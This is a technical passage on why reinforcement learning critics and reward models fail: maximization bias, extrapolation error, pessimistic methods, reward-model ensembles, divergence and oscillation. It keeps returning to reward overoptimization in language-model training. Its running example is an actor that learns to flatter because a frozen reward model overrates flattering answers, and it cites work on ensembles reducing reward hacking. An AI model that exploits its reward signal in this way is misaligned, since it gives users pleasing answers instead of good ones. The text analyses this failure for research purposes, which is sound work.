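In long agent tasks, the bound on the loss can again grow with the number of steps, for two reasons. First, if a reward model scores every step, an error of $\epsilon$ can recur at each one, so over 100 steps without discounting the bound is again $200\epsilon$. Second, the actor's choices determine which states come next, so an early mistake can lead to states missing from the critic's training data. If a value critic is refitted during the task, its errors can also compound, up to the $19{,}800\epsilon$ bound for repeated policy iteration. Giving the agent only one score at the end of the task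 avoids repeated scoring errors, but the agent's mistakes can still lead it to unfamiliar states.

| Source of loss | One scored answer | Long task scored at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fully optimizing a wrong reward | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Repeated policy iteration with a flawed value critic | None beyond the first choice | $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
| What the data must cover | Answers to a fixed set of prompts | Actions and the states they lead to |

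Lowering $\gamma$ makes the bounds smaller but can hide failure. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward need not mean a policy has nearly succeeded. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal after 50 steps is worth only about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal is within about 0.005 of optimal.

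## Why optimization seeks out the critic's overestimates

The bounds in the previous section allow for the worst possible pattern of errors. Optimization makes bad patterns more likely, because the actor picks actions by their scores, and a high score can come from a high true value or from a large positive error. A critic can therefore be right on average over all actions and still overrate the one the actor chooses.

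### Maximization bias

Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(e_1, \dots, e_{10})\big] \approx 1.54\,s$$

This is called maximization bias. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) simulated this case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* and found that the bias grows with the number of actions. It reaches about $3.2s$ for a thousand equally good actions and $4.9s$ for a million.

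Overestimation doesn't require independent errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the errors on $m$ equally good actions add up to zero and have mean square $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions with a root-mean-square error of $s$, this minimum is $s/3$. It occurs when the critic overrates nine actions by $s/3$ each and underrates the tenth by $3s$.

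Maximization bias alone doesn't necessarily make the actor's choices worse. If the true values also vary across actions, independently of the errors and with the same standard deviation $s$, the top score out of ten is about $2.18s$ above average. Half of that excess is error and half is real value, so the actor still gains by choosing the top-scoring action.

Even an unbiased critic can mislead the actor if it scores some actions more accurately than others. Suppose the critic correctly scores a familiar answer at 1. Ten unfamiliar answers are each truly worth 0, and the critic's errors on them average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About 82% of the time, at least one of the ten scores above 1, and the actor chooses a worthless answer over the good one.

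### How the bias builds up in a value critic

A value critic can feed its overestimates back into its own training. Q-learning, a classical method without a separate actor, moves the value of each action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. That last term is a maximum over noisy estimates. If every state has ten equally good actions and each round of updates (or "backup") brings fresh noise, the bias $b$ follows

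$$b_{k+1} = \gamma\,(b_k + 1.54\,s)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate is about $1.5s$ after one round and $97s$ after 100 rounds, and it levels off at about $152s$ ($0.99 \times 1.54s / 0.01$).

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many failures of Q-learning with neural networks to this effect. They showed that if errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, one update overestimates the value by up to $\gamma\epsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average, where $n$ is the number of actions. The bias is largest when all actions are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the others that the errors can't change which action looks best.

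This bias affects the actor's choices because it differs between states. A state with ten equally good actions looks about $1.54s$ better than a state with one such action and nine terrible ones, although the two are worth the same. For a 60-step task with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should be expected to fail if $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, even the best of their learning methods failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. One of their neural networks often learned values too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

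Random rewards cause the same problem even when the critic stores a separate value for every action. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a standard learning rate, Q-learning estimated that every bet was worth more than $22 after 100,000 rounds of updating every action.

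The errors of a frozen reward model that scores finished answers do not build up in this way, so in the ten-action example it overrates the winner by $1.54s$ rather than $152s$. But it makes the same error every time it scores the same answer, whereas a value critic that keeps receiving new data can average its noise away.

### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

The bias arises from using the same estimates to choose an action and to evaluate it. Double Q-learning instead keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, trained on different experiences. When it updates A, it chooses the action in the next state that has the highest estimate in A, but uses B's estimate of that action's value. If the errors in A and B are independent, B is no more likely to overestimate the chosen action than any other, and the bias in the ten-action example falls from $1.54s$ to zero. When the actions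 differ in value, the method tends to underestimate the best action's value, because the action with the highest estimate in A is sometimes not the best.

This helps more when the two critics' errors are more independent. If their errors follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, B overrates A's choice by $\rho \times 1.54s$ on average. At a correlation of 0.5, half the bias remains.

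Van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to DQN, a deep network that learned to play Atari games. They found that DQN often greatly overestimated its future score, and that in two games where the overestimation was extreme, its actual scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the same network as the second critic. It estimated values more accurately and played better, but its two critics are not independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy and trains two value functions that learn from each other.

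An actor that improves by small gradient steps never takes an explicit maximum, but it still moves towards whatever the critic overrates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that this produces overestimates under mild assumptions, and measures them on two simulated walking robots. The Double DQN remedy barely helped there because the actor changed so slowly that the current critic and its older copy were nearly the same, which corresponds to a correlation close to 1.

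TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the training target. In the ten-action example, this rule underestimates the chosen action's value by about $0.05s$ if the critics are independent and has no effect if they are identical. Fujimoto and colleagues, who developed TD3, prefer underestimates because the actor avoids actions that look bad, so those errors do not spread through later updates. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) extends the idea by taking the minimum over several critics.

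### When no new data contradict the critic

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overestimate can be useful because it leads the actor to try the overrated action, and the critic learns from the result. In the example with eleven answers, an actor that receives the exact true reward makes at most ten mistakes before it settles on the familiar answer.

Offline reinforcement learning removes this correction because it trains a policy from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without trying anything new. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that a critic assigns to actions missing from the data. The critic has to estimate the value of such an action from whatever similar examples it has. Even when the data include the action, the estimate can be wrong if more common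 actions dominate the fit.

In one experiment with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, one agent learned in the usual way while a second agent, using the same algorithm, learned from the first agent's data as it came in. The second agent did much worse in every trial, even though both trained on the same dataset. Only the first agent could test its own overestimates by acting on them. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began to prefer actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

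The proposed remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a separate model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts the proposals slightly, and uses the critic to choose among them. For finite tasks without randomness, a simple version provably does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any state in the dataset.

A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons also extrapolates when it scores unfamiliar answers. Running the actor online could correct an offline value critic by providing real rewards, but it does not correct a frozen reward model, which gives the same answer the same inflated score each time.

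McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, observed these guesses directly in a small simulated world with two rooms that gave true reward for staying in the inner room. The agent that gathered the comparisons spent most of its time in that room, so the data contained little information about the outer room. Reward networks gave some places in the outer room spuriously high rewards. When the researchers froze a single network's reward and computed a new policy for it, the results were inconsistent, and many policies earned almost no true reward.

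### Pessimism

If the critic cannot test its guesses, it can lower its scores where it has little evidence. This approach, called pessimism, optimizes a lower estimate of the reward or value instead of the best estimate. In the example with eleven answers, suppose we subtract two standard deviations from each score. The familiar answer stays at 1, and the chance that any unfamiliar answer beats it drops from 82% to about 1.3%. But the actor also misses real improvements. An unfamiliar answer truly worth 2 would beat the familiar one only 16% of the time.

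Pessimism removes the term that caused trouble in the previous section, $\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$, which is the critic's overestimate of the policy that training produces. If $\hat J$ is a lower bound on the true return, this term cannot be positive, and the earlier proof then gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the critic underrates the best policy. The data therefore have to cover the best policy, but not everything the actor might try. The difficulty is finding a lower bound that holds without being so low that it rules out everything new.

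**Conservative Q-learning.** Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training that pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the data. For a single choice, with exact data and a critic that can represent any values, the result is

$$\hat Q(a) = Q(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)} - 1\right)$$

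where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The critic underrates actions that the new policy takes more often than the data did and overrates the others. Only its average over the new policy's actions is a lower bound. As *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, the gap is a chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the data.

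If we apply this formula to the three-answer example, with the reference policy as the source of the data, the penalty is $999\alpha$ for always giving the flattering answer and about $9\alpha$ for always giving the good answer. The penalty depends only on how rare each answer was in the data, not on which one the reward model has misjudged. With limited data, the guarantee requires a large enough $\alpha$, and it doesn't cover actions the data policy never takes.

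Kumar and colleagues report final returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks. But a penalty for leaving the data also keeps the policy close to the data when the data is bad. In two tests that mixed expert and random behaviour, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that performance fell as the share of random behaviour increased.

**Adversarially trained critics.** Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the critic an opponent of the actor. For each policy $\pi$, training looks for the critic $f$ that minimizes

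$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(s, \pi) - f(s, a)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(f, \pi)$$

The first term compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how badly $f$ fits the rewards and transitions in the data. The critic therefore scores the actor as low as it can relative to past behaviour, with a penalty for contradicting the data. The actor then maximizes the first term.

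An actor that copies the policy that collected the data (the behaviour policy) scores exactly zero, whatever the critic does. If the true value function is among the critics considered, any policy's score is at most a positive multiple of its true advantage over the behaviour policy. So as long as the actor can copy the behaviour policy, the best-scoring policy scores at least zero and is at least as good as the behaviour policy, for every $\beta \ge 0$. Doing nearly as well as some better policy requires a suitable $\beta$ and data that cover that policy.

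On a benchmark dataset for the hopping robot, the recorded behaviour scored 14.9, conservative Q-learning 48.6 and the adversarial method 102.5. But on robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations, the adversarial method scored well below the recorded behaviour. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policies could not copy the humans, which would violate an assumption of the proof.

**Pessimistic reward models.** These methods learn from recorded rewards, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't have. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, adapt pessimism to that case. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The method fits the weights, finds all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons,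 and scores each policy by the least favourable of them. With $n$ comparisons, the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;\times\; \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\phi^* - v)\big\|$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\phi^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's answers, and $v$ is a reference vector that the user can choose, such as the features of a common answer. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the comparisons tested, so the second factor is large if they rarely tested what sets the best answers apart.

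Zhu and colleagues use four actions to show why an ordinary fit isn't enough.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$, all with action 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with action 1, one with action 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One, with action 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

Only one comparison, between actions 2 and 3, provides information about the first feature, whose true value is −1. The labeler prefers the worse action in that comparison about 27% of the time. When that happens, the ordinary fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the actor picks action 1 or 2, losing at least 1. The expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons of actions 1 and 2 we add.

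The pessimistic estimate penalizes the first feature heavily because there is little evidence about it. Using this estimate can still lead to action 4, which no labeler saw, because action 4 has only the second feature. Actions 1 and 2 differ only in that feature, so comparing them shows its value. Coverage here requires data on the features that matter, but not on every answer.

For a large language model, this guarantee is weak. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B's feature vector has 4,096 numbers. With 100,000 comparisons, the square root is already about 0.2, and the constant in front of it grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows. Real training also changes the features. When Zhu and colleagues extend their estimation bound to nonlinear rewards, an error term remains no matter how much data there is. They note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with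 neural networks and suggest the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy as a practical substitute.

| Method | Guarantee | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | The estimated value of the policy is not too high | Every action the policy might take |
| Adversarially trained critic | The policy is no worse than past behaviour | Past behaviour only |
| Adversarially trained critic, with a suitable $\beta$ | The policy nearly matches a chosen better policy | That better policy |
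| Pessimistic reward estimate | The policy nearly matches the best policy | The features that set the best policy's answers apart |

### Reward-model ensembles and shared errors

Pessimism requires a measure of how uncertain each of the critic's scores is. For neural networks, a common measure is the disagreement among several reward models trained with different random starting weights or data samples. Developers then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

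Suppose the training comparisons in the three-answer example include no flattering answers. Five reward models all score the good answer at 1, but they score the flattering answer at 3, 1, −1, −2 and −4. An actor trained against the first model alone would learn to flatter. Using either the average or the minimum of the five scores would make the good answer the best choice, because the flattering answer's average is −0.6 and its minimum is −4.

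McKinney and colleagues saw this effect in their two-room world. When they averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the agent that had gathered the comparisons. Each network had spurious rewards in different places, so averaging shrank them. The researchers caution that what works in such small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles in language-model training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, reached the conclusion in its title. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, gives a more guarded conclusion in its subtitle, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

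The main objection to ensembles is that their members make many of the same mistakes. Suppose each reward model's error has standard deviation $s$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $N$ models then has an error with standard deviation

$$s\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

With ten equally good answers, averaging five models with independent errors cuts the maximization bias from $1.54s$ to $0.69s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of each model's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias only falls to $1.19s$, and even an unlimited number of models would leave $1.09s$. Penalizing disagreement between the models cannot fix this, because a shared error does not make their estimates differ. Fujimoto and colleagues noted in 2018 that TD3's two critics were not fully independent, since they learned from the same stored experience and the same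 targets.

More recent work reduces the compute ensembles need, but that can make their members more alike. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) uses a single reward model to score each answer under six differently worded instructions. For each instruction, it averages twelve scores computed with random parts of the final scoring layer switched off. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training against an ordinary reward model made the true reward, as measured by a larger reward model, rise and then fall, whereas with PIRA it kept rising.

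This result doesn't answer the objection. All 72 scores come from the same underlying network, so averaging cannot remove an error that the network makes under every instruction. PIRA also adds an instruction to each of the reward model's training examples. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, that change alone raised accuracy on one dataset from 64.3% to 73.0%, and averaging added only 2.5 points more. The improvement during training may therefore come mostly from a better reward model. The larger model used to measure true reward also belonged to the same family as the reward model, Qwen2.5, so the test could miss errors that both models share.

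Ensembles can correct errors that come from chance, such as their members' different guesses about answers missing from the data, but not errors in the data itself, such as the labelers' preference for flattery in the three-answer example. More comparisons from the same labelers would narrow the range of weights that Zhu and colleagues' method considers, until even its most pessimistic estimate favoured flattery.

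## Divergence, oscillation and convergence to a bad policy

Practitioners call a training run "unstable" when it fails in any of several ways. In divergence, the critic's parameters grow without limit. In oscillation, the policy keeps switching between alternatives. In convergence to a bad policy, the critic and the policy both stop changing, but the policy earns low true reward. This last failure is the easiest to miss because the run looks stable.

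### A critic that diverges

A critic can diverge even with only one weight and two states. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, credit the following example to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The critic estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and of state 2 as $2w$, so both estimates are correct when $w = 0$.

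Suppose training updates only state 1. The temporal-difference error is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)w$, and with step size $\alpha$ the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w = \big(1 + \alpha(2\gamma-1)\big)\,w$$

Unless $w$ starts at zero, it grows whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it grows by 8% per update, so if $w$ starts at 10, it reaches about 22,000 after 100 updates. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

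Each update moves the estimate for state 1 towards its target, $1.8w$, but the target moves 1.8 times as far in the same direction. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this kind of divergence occurs because critics that learn from their own estimates typically don't minimize a fixed objective.

Updating state 2 would correct the error. The temporal-difference error in state 2 is $0.9 \cdot 2w - 2w = -0.2w$, and an update multiplies $w$ by 0.96. Two of these updates roughly cancel one update of state 1. A system left to run enters state 2 once and stays there, so training on the states it visits shrinks $w$ to zero. If training instead updates the two states equally often, $w$ grows by about 4% per pair of updates.

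### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

The two-state example does not explain why training would neglect state 2. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a counterexample in which the neglect comes from a difference between two policies. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* present a version with seven states and two actions. One action leads to one of the first six states at random, and the other leads to the seventh. The policy that gathers the data takes the first action six times out of seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. The critic evaluates a different policy that always goes to the seventh state.

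All rewards are again zero, and the discount factor is 0.99. The critic has eight weights:

$$V(s_i) = 2w_i + w_8 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 6, \qquad V(s_7) = w_7 + 2w_8$$

With more weights than states, this critic could represent any values. The weights start at 1, except for $w_7$, which starts at 10, so the first six states have an estimated value of 3 and the seventh has 12. The target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The error is +8.88 for each of the first six states, whose updates raise the shared weight $w_8$, and −0.12 for the seventh, whose update lowers it. But raising $w_8$ also raises the seventh state's value, and so every state's target. The weights diverge for any positive step size, even if training computes every expected update exactly.

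Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives the name "deadly triad" to the three ingredients of these examples:

- **Function approximation:** states share weights, so changing one state's value changes others.
- **Bootstrapping:** the critic learns from its own estimates of later states.
- **Off-policy data:** the data come from a different policy from the one that the critic evaluates.

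Removing any one of the three conditions stops the growth in the two-state example. With a separate value for each state, raising state 1's value would leave its target unchanged. Without bootstrapping, the critic would fit the actual returns, which are zero. With data from the policy itself, the updates from state 2 would outweigh those from state 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that a linear critic converges if training samples states in proportion to how often the policy visits them. The guarantee doesn't extend to every nonlinear critic, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, cites an example of divergence with on-policy data.

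The triad can also appear in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses the two-state example to warn about this. One inverse reinforcement learning method evaluates a policy that always takes a chosen reference action, using data from people or systems that acted differently.

A common remedy is a target network, an older copy of the critic that supplies the targets. If the copy's weight is $w'$, the target for state 1 is $1.8w'$, and $w$ settles at that value. But if training refreshes the copy each time $w$ reaches its target, every refresh multiplies the estimate by 1.8. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the target network slows the divergence in this example but doesn't prevent it. Never refreshing the copy would prevent it, but the critic would then stay at $1.8w'$, which is wrong unless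 $w'$ was already zero.

### How often deep networks diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested variants of DQN, an Atari-playing network that combines all three ingredients. They ran each of 336 configurations three times on each of 57 games. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in size. They called any estimate beyond this limit "soft divergence".

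The value estimates never grew without limit, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and in 94% of those that bootstrapped after a single step. Waiting ten steps before bootstrapping lowered the rate to 21%. With double Q-learning and a target network, it was about 10%. Larger networks, which the researchers had expected to be more stable, diverged more often under plain Q-learning, though they also played better.

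Many estimates passed a million and later fell below 100. Adding a second learnable parameter to the two-state example reproduced this pattern. Runs with impossible values generally scored worse, but some with values around 1,000 scored reasonably well, probably because the critic still ranked the actions correctly. These were small networks on 2018-era Atari tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a language model's value critic would diverge.

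### Why policies cycle

Oscillation can occur without bootstrapping or off-policy data. Approximate policy iteration fits a critic to the current policy, then switches to the policy that looks best according to that critic. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, explains that if there are finitely many policies, each policy determines the critic's weights, and those weights determine the next policy, then the sequence of policies must eventually repeat. It settles on a single policy only if that policy looks best according to the critic fitted to it. With exact evaluation, only an optimal policy meets this condition, but with an approximate critic, several policies may meet it, or none.

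*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example we can follow by hand. From the start state, the actor goes either left through states B and D or right through C and E, and then the episode ends. Going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0. The critic must give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

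Suppose the left path gives rewards of −1 and then 1, and the right path gives −1 and then 3. When the actor goes left, the critic correctly learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1. It therefore also values C at 1, so going right looks better and the actor switches. The critic then learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3, which makes B look worth 3, and the actor switches back. After each refit, the critic is exactly right about every state the actor visits, but it is wrong about the other path, which the actor needs accurate values for to compare the two.

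Changing the order of the rewards changes the outcome:

| Rewards on the left path | Rewards on the right path | What policy iteration does |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | −1, then 3 | Switches between left and right forever |
| 1, then −1 | 3, then −1 | Stays on whichever path it starts on |
| 1, then −1 | −1, then 3 | Always ends up going left |

In the last row, an actor that goes right soon switches to going left, because B again looks worth 3. Once it goes left, D's value of −1 makes C look bad, so the actor never goes right again. Policy iteration has converged to the worst available policy, with no error on the states that policy visits.

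Changing the policy gradually doesn't solve the problem. Young and Sutton trained actor-critic algorithms on the same tasks. In the task where policy iteration cycles, the actors settled on going right at random half the time, the point at which the critic assigns both paths the same value. This policy earns a return of 1, half the best possible. In the task where policy iteration always ends up going left, the actors did too.

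A larger critic helped. A deep Q-network with four hidden units learned to perform well on all three tasks, while one with two hidden units usually settled on the wrong path in the last task. Young and Sutton argue that limited capacity will still matter because the world is larger than any network.

### Bounded oscillation and its cost

Weights can oscillate without diverging. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved this for SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the actor takes next. Each policy moves the weights towards its own target. There are finitely many policies, so the targets all lie in a bounded region, and the weights also end up in a bounded region. Gordon adds that this region is too large to give much assurance that the values are useful.

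The weights may converge while the policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, calls this "chattering". It happens when the weights are on a boundary between two policies, where tiny changes in the weights determine which policy looks better. But rapid switching in a deep network isn't necessarily this kind of oscillation. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found more switching in larger networks, even though these should approximate values better, and describes oscillation as an unlikely explanation.

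Bertsekas suspects that oscillation lowered scores in Tetris, a standard test for these methods. Temporal-difference methods using 22 features of the board averaged a few thousand points. Random search over the weights of the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000, so the features don't explain the low scores. But two other results weaken the case for oscillation. A policy-gradient method also scored only a few thousand, and Scherrer, who repeated some of the original experiments, got different results that looked more like ordinary learning.

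In theory, cycling is expensive. With critic errors of at most $\epsilon$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound from the earlier section was $19{,}800\epsilon$ for policies that keep changing and $198\epsilon$ for a policy that converges. Bertsekas gives a short proof of the better bound. If the policy has converged, the critic that chose its actions was evaluating that same policy. It misjudges the value of each next state by at most $\epsilon$, so changing one action and then returning to the policy can gain at most $2\gamma\epsilon$. Allowing a change at every later step as well gives

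$$2\gamma\epsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

When policies cycle, the critic that chose the new policy was evaluating the old one. It therefore does not directly show how much a change to the new policy could gain. A weaker argument still applies, but its bound is looser by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The better bound still depends on the largest error in any state, visited or not. In the task where the actor always ends up going left, the critic is wrong by 3 about both states on the right path. The actor can therefore converge to the worst policy without violating the bound.

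Bertsekas proves that policies do converge if the critic groups states and averages within each group using weights that don't depend on the policy. We can try this on the task that cycled, weighting the two states in each pair equally. The values then solve

$$V_{BE} = \tfrac12(-1 + V_{CD}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 3, \qquad V_{CD} = \tfrac12(-1 + V_{BE}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1$$

which gives $V_{BE} = 4/3$ and $V_{CD} = 2/3$ whatever the actor does. The cycle stops, but the actor goes left every time and earns 0. While it was cycling, it earned 2 half the time.

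### Stability with a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model can't diverge, because its parameters don't change. Freezing it also removes one cause of oscillation. If the reward model and the reference policy are fixed, the learned reward minus the KL penalty is a fixed function of the actor's parameters. An actor that follows the exact gradient of this function in small enough steps raises it at every step until the gradient reaches zero, so it can never return to an earlier policy. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes the training curve noisy but doesn't change the objective.

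The warmth model from the three-answer example shows how this stability can keep the actor at a bad policy. The model scores the ordinary, good and flattering answers at 0, $w$ and $3w$. Suppose we refit $w$ to true rewards after every policy change, and the actor always switches to the highest-scoring answer, except for 1% of answers, which it draws from the reference policy. When the actor mostly gives ordinary answers, the best fit is $w \approx 0.78$, so it switches to flattery. The best fit then becomes about −1.67, so the actor switches back to ordinary answers. Its true reward alternates between about 0 and −5. If we instead freeze the model at $w = 1$, the cycle ends and the actor flatters permanently.

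Refitting works much better when the actor moves slowly. On the tilted path from the earlier section, an actor with a refitted warmth model would stop at a tilt of about 0.94, where $w$ reaches zero. Its true reward there is 0.145, just below the peak of 0.146. With the frozen model, the actor goes past that point, and the learned reward keeps climbing smoothly while the true reward falls.

A value head, the part of a language model that acts as the value critic, can still diverge or contribute to oscillation even when the reward model is frozen. The rewards in the two-state example and in Young and Sutton's tasks were fixed and correct, but the critics still failed. The risk of divergence depends on how the value head is trained. Fitting it to the final scores of fresh answers involves no bootstrapping and little off-policy data. Bootstrapping from later tokens while reusing answers from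 older policies combines all three elements of the triad.

Young and Sutton point out that policy-gradient methods avoid these problems if they use actual returns instead of a learned value function, because they then follow unbiased estimates of the gradient of a fixed objective. When the reward model is frozen, however, that objective is the learned reward.

### What the usual diagnostics reveal

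During training, developers commonly watch the value critic's loss, its value error, the average learned score and the actor's distance from the reference policy. The loss compares the critic's estimates with its training targets, while the value error compares them with the rewards the actor goes on to collect.

| Diagnostic | Divergence | Oscillation | Settling on a bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
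| Value critic's loss | Grows | Jumps when the policy switches | Can be near zero |
| Learned score | May not change | Usually rises and falls repeatedly | Levels off, often after a smooth rise |
| Value error | Grows, often past any possible return | Jumps when the policy switches | Can be near zero |
| Distance from reference policy | May not change | Usually rises and falls | Often grows, as it also does for good policies |

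Value error is the best test for divergence. The loss can be low even when the critic is wrong, because the targets may come from the critic itself. For example, with a target network that training never refreshes, the loss on state 1 falls to zero at $w = 1.8w'$, whatever the true value is. The score may not change at all when the critic diverges, and in the two-state example it stays at zero throughout. A simple check is whether the value estimates are possible. If a reward model's scores lie between 0 and 3 and there is no KL penalty, a value estimate of 40 must be wrong.

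Oscillation is easier to detect from the score than from the distance to the reference policy. If the reference policy in Young and Sutton's tasks goes left or right with equal probability, then always going left and always going right both have a KL divergence of 0.69 from it. If the learned policy switched back and forth between these two, the distance would stay constant while the score alternated between 0 and 2. Comparing each policy with the one before it would also show the switches.

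None of the four can distinguish a good policy from one that exploits the reward model. The loss and the value error only measure how well the value critic predicts the learned reward. The distance from the reference policy doesn't show whether a policy is good either. In the three-answer example, the policy with a tilt of 2 has a KL divergence of about 1.2 from the reference policy and a true reward of −0.63. The policy that always gives the good answer is almost twice as far away, at 2.3, and has a true reward of 1.

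## What adaptive control learned about controllers tuned to a fixed model

Control engineers call the system they want to control, such as an aircraft or a distillation column, the plant. A controller measures the plant's output and chooses its input. Engineers never know a plant exactly, so they have long fitted a model to data and optimized the controller against that model. The model corresponds to the critic and the controller to the actor.

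Certainty equivalence means designing the controller as if the fitted model were the true plant. *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design* (Zang, Bitmead and Gevers, 1995) distinguishes the designed loop, in which the controller runs on the model, from the achieved loop, in which it runs on the plant. Training a policy against a frozen reward model without allowing for the model's errors is also certainty equivalence. The learned reward measures performance in the designed loop, and the true reward measures it in the achieved loop.

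### A model that is good only for gentle controllers

Suppose an engineer fits the model $\dot y = -y + u$, where $u$ is the input and $y$ the output. Under a constant input, the output closes about 63% of the remaining gap every second. Control engineers write this model as $1/(s+1)$, where $s$ stands for differentiation. The real plant also has two short lags of a tenth of a second each:

$$\hat P(s) = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad P(s) = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)^2}$$

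The two are hard to tell apart by switching on a constant input. The difference between their outputs peaks at 15% of the final value about a third of a second after the start, and falls to about 1% after three seconds.

Now add a proportional controller, $u = K(r - y)$, which pushes in proportion to the gap between the desired output $r$ and the actual one. On the model, this gives

$$\dot y = -(1+K)\,y + K r$$

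The output settles at $rK/(1+K)$ with a time constant of $1/(1+K)$ seconds. The loop is stable for every positive gain $K$, and a higher gain makes it faster and more accurate. A designer who follows certainty equivalence would therefore choose the highest gain the hardware allows.

On the real plant, the loop is stable if every root of the following polynomial has a negative real part:

$$(s+1)(0.1s+1)^2 + K = 0.01s^3 + 0.21s^2 + 1.2s + (1+K)$$

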